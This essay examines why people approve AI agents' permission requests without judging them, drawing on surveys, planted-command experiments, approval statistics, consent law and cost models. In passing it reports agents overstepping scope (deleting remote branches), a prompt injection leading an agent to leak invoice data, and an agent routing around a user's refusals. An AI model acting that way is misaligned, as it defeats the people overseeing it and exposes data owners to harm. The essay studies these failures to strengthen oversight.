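# When people approve AI requests just to end the conversation

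## What an approval is for, and how it can be given without agreement

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, by running commands, editing files or using other services. Many agents pause before some of those steps and ask a person, the overseer, to allow or deny the next one. This request is called a permission prompt. The prompt is a safeguard only if the overseer decides by judging the action, but overseers sometimes approve because they are tired, feel awkward or want to be left alone.

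Suppose a coding agent has asked a developer for permission sixty times since lunch, and the developer has approved every request. It is now evening, and a release is due tonight. The agent asks to run `python3 setup.py` and will do nothing more until someone answers. The developer presses "allow" without reading the request and returns to another window.

People who use such agents describe much the same thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 20.6% reported approving by default.

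### Checking and authorising

An approval should both check an action and authorise it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the check to aviation, where a person's role is to prevent unintended harm, and the authorisation to work on autonomous weapons, where it is to authorise consequential actions. The check requires attention from someone competent who would stop the action if it were wrong, and the authorisation requires a decision by the person entitled to make it.

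Checking an action and authorising it can happen separately. A colleague looking over the developer's shoulder can check the command but isn't entitled to authorise it. A developer who tells the agent to do as it likes with a scratch folder has authorised many actions without checking any of them.

Authorisation also has a scope, and agents can exceed it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its own coding agent, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. An automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, can misjudge the scope too. Anthropic tested one on 52 real cases of agents going beyond their task, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses the company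 examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the action at hand.

A human overseer's click creates a similar problem for anyone who reads the log later. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) observes that the major agent platforms have settled on a pattern in which the agent pauses and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. The same command runs whether the overseer approved it attentively or out of exhaustion, and the record usually shows only the decision, not the reason for it.

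Oversight is harder because the overseer is usually also the user. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the same person has a goal of their own and must supervise the system that pursues it. The developer in the example wants the release out and is also the only person who can delay it.

### Attrition-driven approval and its look-alikes

An attrition-driven approval is given to get rid of the request, because of fatigue, discomfort or pressure, without the overseer agreeing to the action. Fatigue includes the effort of reading and deciding, as well as approval fatigue, in which overseers pay less attention to what they are approving as prompts accumulate. Discomfort comes from refusing, which can mean having to explain oneself or seeming difficult. Pressure comes from the situation, such as a deadline, a request that keeps returning or a manager waiting for the result. All three can contribute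 to a single approval.

Whether an approval is attrition-driven depends on why the overseer said yes, so the approved action may well be harmless. A rough test is to imagine that refusing would have caused no delay, argument or further prompts. The overseer agreed to the action if they would still have wanted it, but not if they would have had no view or would have wanted to look first.

Several other kinds of approval produce the same click and need different remedies.

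An overseer who refuses a request, hears a reason and changes their mind has agreed to it, even if late. From outside, this looks the same as an overseer who refuses, is asked four more times and gives in without changing their opinion of the action, because in both cases the log contains a refusal followed by an approval.

**Trust in the machine.** *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, repeats the usual definition of automation bias, from Mosier and colleagues: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They then miss problems the system failed to flag (omission errors) or follow wrong advice (commission errors). The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be enabled to remain aware of this tendency. An overseer with automation bias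 believes an action is fine because the agent proposed it, whereas a worn-down overseer may approve it without believing anything about it. Evidence of the agent's past mistakes might correct the trusting overseer, but it gives the worn-down overseer more to read.

*Deciding with the machine*, an October 2026 essay on nursing, compares two hospital scenes. In one, a ward nurse who has had weeks of false alarms reflexively dismisses the third sepsis alert of the night for patients who seem stable on examination. In the other, a novice who relies almost entirely on the system delays reporting a patient's decline because it has flagged nothing. In practice, fatigue and overreliance overlap. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, suggests that automation bias may itself arise because people tend to take the route of least cognitive effort, and reports that it grows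 under high workload. A tired overseer may therefore also become more trusting, and it seems doubtful that anyone could sort every click into one category. Salerno and colleagues warn, based on their interviews, that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that tools should not treat it as growing trust.

A person can approve a request without understanding it. Reading the prompt would have helped the developer very little, because `python3 setup.py` looks ordinary but runs whatever the script contains, and the prompt does not display the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, uses this command as an example and counts 31 reports in which approval prompts were uninformative because they showed commands but not their effects on the files.

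Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a harder version of the problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note then lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it asks to send to the auditor. Because the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule. The researchers gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. Participants who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and answered only 57% of the comprehension questions correctly. Those who also saw the exact command, the user's original restriction and a full log of events approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. Each group had only 20 people, but the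 difference suggests that many of the bad approvals came from missing information. Long-run fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since sessions lasted about 20 minutes. Where fatigue is the cause, showing more information is a poor remedy because it gives people more to read.

It can be sensible to approve a request without reading it. Three of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, where a sandbox (an isolated workspace) limits the damage a mistake can do. An overseer who thinks "anything in this folder is fine, I have a copy" is applying a decision they have made about a whole class of actions, and they would still defend it the next morning. The developer in the example could defend their approval in this way only if they had considered what the agent was able to reach.

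### Consent and acquiescence

American courts have had to decide when a yes counts as consent, because police may search a home without a warrant if the occupant consents. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the answer of Hattie Leath, a 66-year-old widow who lived at the end of a mile-long dirt road. Four officers came to her door, and one said he had a search warrant. "Go ahead," she replied, and opened the door. The officers found a rifle, which the prosecution used as evidence against her grandson. When the defence challenged the search, the prosecutor did not rely on any warrant and argued instead that Leath had consented.

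Leath testified that the officer never read her the warrant and that she took him at his word. "I went on about my work," she said. She also testified that she had let the officers search of her own free will. The U.S. Supreme Court held that she had not consented. A prosecutor who relies on consent must prove that the person gave it freely, and acquiescence to a claim of lawful authority does not prove that. Her statement about free will did not change the result, partly because the transcript had merged the lawyers' questions with her answers and so attributed some of their words to her. The Court also rejected the idea that what a search finds can justify it. Later state courts kept the distinction between acquiescence and consent. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Consent* (2007) page, for example, records a ruling that acquiescence to an unlawful assertion of police authority is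 not equivalent to consent.

Much of this applies to AI agents. The word "allow" in a log is evidence of agreement but not proof of it, and a harmless outcome does not turn an unread yes into an authorisation after the fact. Justice Harlan, concurring, pointed out that nobody could know what Leath would have done if the officer had not mentioned a warrant, because she never faced that situation. This is a difficulty for any test of agreement, including one that asks what an overseer would have answered if refusing had no drawbacks. That test defines agreement clearly, but its result usually cannot be known for a single click, so researchers have to compare groups of people under different conditions.

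*Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973) shows the limits of the analogy. At 2:40 one morning, a California police officer stopped a car with a burned-out headlight and asked one of the men in it, Joe Alcala, whether he could search it. Alcala said, "Sure, go ahead," and helped by opening the trunk. Police found stolen checks under a seat. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search, although nobody had shown that Alcala knew he could refuse. It held that courts must consider all the circumstances, including subtly coercive questions and the "possibly vulnerable subjective state of the person who consents". The Court took this approach from its confession cases, where the relevant factors had included prolonged, repeated questioning and sleep deprivation.

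The opinion also explains why no simple formula works. If "voluntary" means only that someone chose between alternatives, then even a confession under brutal treatment is voluntary. If it means that the person would have spoken without any official prompting, almost no confession is. Persuasion remains allowed. The Court cited an earlier case in which a filling station operator first refused to hand over ration coupons and soon gave way without force or threats, and that consent stood. (The earlier opinion itself called this "acquiescence in the demand", so judges have not used the word with perfect consistency.)

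By these standards the developer's yes would probably count as consent, since nobody coerced anyone and an agent that asks to run a script claims no lawful authority to do so. Attrition-driven approval is therefore a wider category than legal acquiescence, with good reason. The law of searches protects a person against the state, so courts look at what the police did. A permission prompt exists so that a person will judge an action that may also harm other people. If they approve it without judging it, the safeguard has failed, whether or not anybody applied force. An overseer who accepts the role may be responsible for the damage, as someone who signs a contract unread is bound by it, but the action has still gone unchecked.

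### Approval rate and catch rate

The approval rate is the share of all requests that the overseer allows, and the catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the overseer refuses. The approval rate is easy to count but doesn't show the catch rate, though discussions of oversight often cite it as if it did. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, 2 of them harmful. An overseer who refuses only those 2 has an approval rate of 98% and a catch rate of 100%. An overseer who instead refuses 2 harmless requests and allows the rest has the same approval rate but a catch rate of 0%.

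| Overseer | Harmless requests allowed | Harmful requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 98 of 98 | 2 of 2 | 98% | 100% |
| Allows everything | 98 of 98 | 0 of 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses two harmless requests by mistake | 96 of 98 | 0 of 2 | 98% | 0% |
| Refuses whenever in doubt | 78 of 98 | 2 of 2 | 78% | 100% |

A perfect overseer and a useless one can both approve 98%. The reason is visible in the general formula. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *g* the share of harmless requests that the overseer allows, and *c* the catch rate. Then

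approval rate = (1 − *h*) × *g* + *h* × (1 − *c*).

When *h* is 2%, raising the catch rate from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by only two points, so the approval rate almost entirely reflects how people treat harmless requests.

A high approval rate becomes informative once we know the share of requests that are harmful, *h*. An overseer cannot catch more harmful requests than they refuse, so the catch rate is at most (1 − approval rate) ÷ *h*. At an approval rate of 97%, an overseer catches at most 30% of harmful requests if 10% of all requests are harmful. If 3% or fewer are harmful, the limit is 100% or above, so the approval rate does not restrict what the catch rate could be.

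This affects how to read the best-known figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97% and infers that many users click through by reflex. It also grants that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands, so the 97% alone cannot support that inference. The stronger evidence is a separate experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. This was a planted test, in which experimenters insert a request they know is bad to see whether people will refuse it. Computing a catch rate requires knowing which requests are harmful.

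A catch rate is also misleading on its own, because an overseer who refuses everything scores 100%. Hossain and colleagues therefore report approval rates for both unsafe and harmless requests. With the conventional prompt, their participants approved 91.7% of the harmless requests and caught 45% of the unsafe ones, for an overall approval rate of 73%. That is lower than 97% but still too high, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and a perfect overseer would have approved 50%.

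## How often people approve AI agents' requests without judging them

In the largest test so far to plant dangerous commands in permission prompts, 910 of 1,053 people approved the one they saw. Anthropic, which published the result in August 2026, had hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

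Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Given the large sample, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Each tester met only one such command, so we can't tell from this result whether about one person in seven is always vigilant or everyone is vigilant only some of the time.

The company's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. So a model, at least, could usually recognise the danger from the command and its context.

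### How much the decline explains

Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This steep drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If testers had kept refusing at 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%.

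That share depends on when the testers met the command. If all of them had met it after 50 prompts, they would have caught it about 53 times and missed it 1,000 times. The decline would explain about 126 of those misses, and the other seven in eight would have occurred at the early rate too. Some developers answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, so they may spend much of their time past the 50-prompt mark.

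Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. After 50 prompts, the testers were refusing dangerous commands hardly more often than that, though the comparison is rough because they are a different group of people.

Some of the decline may come from differences between the people who saw the command early and those who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more people who were careless from the start.

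The early 17% also shouldn't be treated as the catch rate of people with no habit of approving. Testers who had used coding agents for months may have arrived with that habit, which would show in their first few answers. The calculation only separates the fatigue that builds up within one session from everything else, including older habits, indifference to a disposable environment and not knowing what a command does. OpenAI, describing its own coding agent, Codex, likewise attributes poorly understood approvals to "lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both". The experiment can't show how much each of these causes contributes.

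### What people catch when they are looking

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game. Players approved or denied an imaginary coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some would be malicious. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. About 7% of players approved everything.

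Players of a game about command-line security missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a disk, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. If the two sets of commands were similar, lack of knowledge would explain only a minority of the testers' misses, because most testers could have recognised the danger if they had looked for it. But the company gives no examples of its commands, and people who choose to play such a game probably know more about command-line security than most.

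Even alert players missed some threats, most often `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The game displayed the script in a log just above the prompt, including the part that sent data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players approved the command. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked one harmless command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. Players missed more threats again towards the end of a game, which might be early fatigue, though Wauters points out that they may have rushed as time ran out.

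The volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues had no task except reviewing requests. Those who saw a conventional prompt were in no great hurry, taking a median of 16.3 seconds per decision, but they caught only 45% of the unsafe requests. The group with the best of the four interfaces caught about 76%.

| Test | Share of requests that were harmful | What participants were doing | Catch rate |
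|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Coding, with prompts along the way | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | Reviewing requests | 45% |
| Wauters | About 34% | Looking for threats, against the clock | About 66% |

People caught far less when harmful requests were rare and reviewing them wasn't the main task. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the dominant risk when violations are rare, but the three tests also used different people, commands and incentives, so we can't tell from them how much rarity mattered. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to give similar people the same commands and vary only how often the harmful ones appeared.

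No independent team appears to have repeated the Anthropic experiment. The most similar studies are these two tests and Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). According to Salerno and colleagues, a person had explicitly approved most of the simulated agent's overreach in Yan's study. All three studies support the broad finding that people approve many harmful requests, but none supports a figure as low as 13.6%.

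### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic published its experiment in the announcement that an automated reviewer would replace permission prompts as the default for many of its customers. A low human catch rate was the best argument for that change. That doesn't make the number wrong, and the vendor rather than Anthropic recorded the testers' answers, but it does make the missing details more important. For instance, Anthropic reports no refusal rate for the harmless prompts in the same sessions, so nobody can calculate how well the testers told harmless prompts from harmful ones.

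The testers' level of expertise is also unclear. The article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, calls them "paid developers". Willison (2026) accepted the general point about confirmation fatigue, but asked for more independent confirmation of a different claim in the announcement, about the reviewer's resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

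The setting could have biased the result in either direction. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so catch rates in real use would be even lower. But these testers had no codebase of their own to lose. A developer who would never let an agent delete their own repository might approve the same command in a throwaway environment, especially when they are there to finish a coding task. The second bias seems more serious, because the experiment removed the main reason to read a prompt.

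Evidence from real projects is less direct, but it indicates that people let some seriously harmful actions through even when they have something at stake. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

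However, the comparison can't show how often people catch harmful actions. Users chose which mode to work in, so the tasks may have differed, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Users in manual mode also may not have seen every harmful action, because about half of active command-line users have set standing rules that let some commands run without an approval prompt.

### Approval rates in everyday use

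In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97%. Growing fatigue could have caused the rise, but so could better models that proposed fewer objectionable actions, or a change in how the company counted. The spread of standing rules makes the rise slightly more worrying, because these rules should remove the most routine requests, and a larger share of the rest should deserve refusal.

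Users of Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, approve requests at almost the same rate. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that over one week Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its tool calls (individual actions such as running a command) and users approved 97.1% of those requests. That means users stopped about one in 220 of all tool calls. The data and the product are both separate, but the post also announces an automated reviewer that runs on an Anthropic model, so Amazon had a similar case to make.

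Both approval rates leave out people who have turned off the prompts. In the same week, 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with every tool trusted in advance. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports of trouble involved users who had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

#### Why users reject plans more often than commands

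Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and Anthropic reads the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. The rejections show that users are willing to say no to an agent, but the lower rate for permission requests isn't proof that users fail to scrutinise them, because plans may be wrong more often.

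Plans may attract more legitimate objections than single commands do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings and bad approaches are often easier to see in a plan than in a single command.

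Rejecting a plan is also easier than refusing a command. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, before the agent has done anything, and "no" often means "change the second step". Refusing a command interrupts work already under way, and it may achieve little. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

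So the gap probably arises partly because people pay different amounts of attention to plans and commands, and partly because the two differ in what there is to object to. Experimenters could separate these causes by inserting a bad plan in some sessions and an equally harmful command in others, then comparing how often people catch each.

### What overseers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a fifth of respondents admitted approving by default, while 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim. Respondents could report more than one habit, so these answers overlap. Many said they read selectively, with 31.8% looking at which file the request names and 76.6% taking more care when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges.

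If a fifth of overseers approve by default and the rest check at least the risky requests, a clearly dangerous command should be refused far more than 13.6% of the time. The two figures come from different groups of people, so they needn't match, but a gap this wide suggests that people overestimate how well they read requests. The researchers had no logs to check the answers against. They recruited through their own contacts, social media and online forums, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions.

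The same survey gives some support to the idea that people's care declines over months, which a single test session can't measure. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another said that when something is due in three hours, "I'm not going to read anything." A third interviewee became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

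Many developers who check an agent's code closely pay much less attention to the actions they let it take, so carelessness with prompts doesn't seem to be part of a generally careless character. Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. They found that 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

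Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve freely may be more likely to run into incidents, or some other difference between the groups may explain both their awareness of incidents and their approvals. Either seems more likely than that hearing about incidents made people careless. Whatever the cause, the result gives little reason to hope that warnings about risk would fix the problem.

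Some of the approvals "without close review" in these self-reports may be reasonable, because the developer had already judged that whole class of actions. Of the respondents to Wu and colleagues, 57% also said they rely on watching the agent and stopping it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a study of millions of interactions found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Interrupting can correct an agent heading in the wrong direction, but it comes too late to stop a command that deletes a database in half a second.

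Some of the decline in careful checking may have causes other than AI agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents began contributing to their projects. Their reviews of proposed code became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did reviews in comparable projects without agent activity, which suggests a wider change in how developers work. The study covers code review, not permission prompts. However, the surveys of permission prompts have no such comparison group, so a similar change could account for part of what their respondents report.

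### When doing nothing counts as approval

Some agents carry on unless the overseer stops them, so approval takes no effort. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, with 22 people and a browsing agent, OpenAI's Operator. Participants completed eight tasks themselves on mock shopping, social media and video sites, and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Letting the recording play on counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

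Most participants stepped in as soon as they noticed something unexpected, but otherwise accepted the agent's choices without much thought. They focused so closely on what the agent did that they missed the alternatives. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone.

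Yet people who oversaw the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the sixteen designs, equally often on four and less often on two. With the pre-ticked box, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Overseers did better partly because they often abandoned a task when the agent did something odd, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so escaped manipulations they had never identified. But participants lost nothing by abandoning a task, whereas a user who wants to buy something has a reason to let the agent continue.

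Some of the overseers' success was also due to the agent. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it had performed best in an earlier round without human overseers, when it avoided eleven of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The overseers had their five worst results on the designs that Operator had asked about. Only 25% avoided registering for an account they didn't need, and 33% avoided a design that disguised important information. People working alone also did worst on these five, so the designs may simply be hard to spot, and only about eleven people saw each one in each condition.

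However, when the agent explicitly asked participants to confirm an action, such as an order, they almost always examined it before agreeing. These requests were rare and came at obviously important moments, and each session lasted only about an hour, so participants had little chance to get used to being asked.

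## What reading and refusing cost the overseer

An overseer who receives a permission prompt has to decide whether to read it and, if they see a problem, whether to refuse. Reading and refusing both take effort immediately, while the benefit is uncertain and may go to somebody else.

Reading is worth the overseer's time only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, *d* the chance that reading reveals the harm, *L* the loss that the overseer would bear if the harmful action ran, and *c* the cost of reading.

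Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, reading reveals the harm half the time, and reading takes 20 seconds, slightly longer than volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues spent on a conventional prompt. If a harmful action would take the overseer two hours to repair, reading each request saves the overseer 1/1,000 × 0.5 × 7,200 seconds, or 3.6 seconds, on average. That is less than the 20 seconds it takes to read, so the overseer skips it. But if the organisation would lose 200 hours to the same action, reading saves the organisation 360 seconds on average, 18 times as long as the reading takes.

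With these numbers, reading becomes worth the overseer's time once they stand to lose about 11 hours, or once one request in 180 is harmful.

Now suppose the overseer does read the prompt and something looks wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the action is harmful, given what they have seen, and *r* the cost of refusing, which includes delay, rework, explanation and argument. Refusing pays only if

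*q* × *L* > *r*.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a clean-up command will delete files somebody needs. The expected loss from approving it is 12 minutes for the overseer and 20 hours for the organisation. If refusing means spending half an hour finding another way, the overseer expects to save time by approving a command they think shouldn't run.

### Unread approvals and concessions

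The overseer can therefore fail by approving without reading, or by reading, seeing the problem and approving anyway. These failures need different remedies. Clearer prompts lower *c* and raise *d*, and removing harmless requests raises *p* for those that remain. These changes encourage reading, but they do little for someone who has already seen the problem and can't wait. Refusing has to be easier for that person, for instance because the agent can do other work in the meantime.

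The two failures are also connected, because reading is useful only to an overseer who would act on what they find. If reading reveals the harm for certain, its value to the overseer is *p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*). In the example, an expected hour and a half of argument over a refusal would cut that value from 3.6 seconds to 0.9. If refusing would take more time than the overseer stands to lose, they have no reason to read the request. Some apparent carelessness may therefore come from how long refusals take, which a better-written prompt wouldn't fix.

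Clean evidence of people giving in is hard to find. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Every prompt described the action in plain words, including any data, recipient or amount involved. Participants allowed 94% of the actions that their task required and 40% of the seven that went beyond it, so they were telling the two apart to some degree. Approval of the seven ranged from 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling to 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight.

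These figures don't show which people gave in and which liked the idea. Refusing had almost no downside in a simulation that lasted about 11 minutes, and many travellers would welcome a call to the airport, so agreement probably explains many of these approvals. To measure concessions, an experimenter would have to ask participants what they thought of each action and vary the downside of refusing it.

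### Herley's argument that ignoring advice can be rational

Long before AI agents, *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) made a similar argument that ordinary computer users who ignore security advice are usually behaving rationally. By Herley's standard, advice does more good than harm only if the burden of following it is less than Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm a victim suffers. This is the reading condition with Δ*p* in place of *p* × *d*.

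Everyone spends effort following the advice, but only the few who would have become victims benefit, so the advice justifies very little effort per person. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that prevented every attack would save an average of 0.98 seconds per user per day. Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which fake websites steal passwords. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, which at ten hours each averages 2.2 minutes per user per year. Spending a minute a day checking web addresses would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much. Herley could also find no evidence that certificate warnings, which browsers show when they can't verify a website's identity, had ever saved anyone from harm.

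Users also bore little of the financial loss. Major American banks promised to refund stolen money, and federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the theft within two days of discovering it.

Herley argues that users have little reason to prevent losses that their bank will cover. Separately, he argues that following the advice costs the whole population more than the attack does, no matter who pays for the damage.

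The usual reply is that Herley leaves out harm to others. A commenter on Schneier's blog post *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), which quoted Herley's abstract with approval, argued that phishing would become more lucrative and more common if people stopped checking web addresses. Herley's count of losses would then understate what checking prevents. That seems right, but the effect would have to be enormous to close a 164-fold gap. The reply is much stronger against the argument about refunds. Refunds explain why a customer doesn't bother to check, but the bank still loses the money.

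With AI agents, the two arguments can lead to opposite conclusions. In the worked example, the overseer saves 20 seconds by not reading and leaves the organisation with an expected loss of 360. Herley's conclusion applies to a hobbyist whose agent can only damage the hobbyist's own files, but not to a developer whose agent can leak customer records. Herley's reasoning explains why the developer skips reading the prompt but doesn't justify doing so.

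An overseer who cares about other people's losses will count them in *L*, so the gap between private and total loss may be narrower than in the example. But Fagan and Khan (2016), in *Why Do They Do What They Do?*, surveyed 290 people about common computer security advice, such as updating software, and found that individual reasons outweighed social ones. Fagan's dissertation (2017) likewise reports that users rarely consider others in these decisions, and that people who ignore expert recommendations commonly see less risk in doing so. Employees who oversee an agent on their employer's systems may, however, feel more responsible than people looking after their own devices.

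Prompt designers can also ignore the burden they put on others. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), Böhme and Grossklags argue that every false alarm or unnecessary request uses up attention that other requests need. A software company can add another prompt for almost no money, but the overseer has to deal with it each time it appears. A pointless prompt therefore takes 20 seconds to read and also leaves the overseer with less attention for other requests.

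### When the overseer wants the task finished

An overseer who is also the agent's user has more to lose by refusing. A developer with a release due tonight bears all the harm of a delay but perhaps only a small part of the harm from a leak.

Interruptions alone may slow developers down. Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted its automated reviewer, people who use it submit about 25% more code changes. The most productive teams may have been the most eager to adopt it, so approval prompts may not account for the whole difference. But a developer who attributes even half of it to prompts has a strong reason to keep the agent working.

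Workplaces can add to this pressure. Another commenter on Schneier's post imagined two equally skilled employees who handle sensitive data, only one of whom takes the time to protect it. As long as nothing goes wrong, the careless one gets more done and wins the promotion. The example is hypothetical, but the difficulty is real for managers, who see output every week and may never see the incident that a careful employee prevented. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review of agents' code becomes rational even for someone who intends to be careful.

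Lijo's (2026) model of checking AI-written drafts, in *Counting the Bandages*, helps show how much it matters who bears the loss from a missed error. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average if there is one, that repairing it takes ten minutes, and that missing it makes someone lose 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Lijo notes that the loss often falls on someone other than the worker. If the worker bore only 60 of the 600 minutes, the worker's threshold would rise to 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. It would then be sensible for the worker to approve drafts without checking them, even if the system was wrong one time in eleven.

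In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the error rate keeps checking until the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute. That level of risk is the same however good the system is, so as the system improves, the worker checks less and lets through as many errors as before. Quality improves only once the system's error rate falls below the threshold at which the worker stops checking altogether. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people find errors, but it gives a reason to doubt that a somewhat safer agent will lead to fewer harmful approvals if its overseers check proportionately less.

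Mitchell and colleagues propose separating roles so that whoever oversees the agent doesn't benefit from approving its work. They would also replace productivity targets that discourage scrutiny with rewards for good oversight. Their position paper doesn't test these remedies.

Having a colleague review requests instead of the user should make refusing easier, because the colleague's own release isn't at stake. But the colleague knows the task less well, so they will take longer to read each request and will notice less. If nobody holds them responsible for damage, they have even less reason to read than the user did, and requests the user would have approved to end the conversation will be approved unread instead. Holding them responsible for damage but not for delay could lead them to refuse anything unfamiliar. Separating the roles therefore probably works only if the colleague has time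 set aside for reviewing and is held responsible for both harmful approvals and needless refusals.

### How well the model fits behaviour

Experiments support the idea that people check more when checking is easier or more is at stake. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, and when the AI's route was highlighted on the maze instead of given as a written list of directions. In one version, the route changed colour wherever it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small and nobody was waiting impatiently for them to agree, but the result suggests that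 people seldom approve a mistake when seeing it takes no effort and rejecting it causes no trouble.

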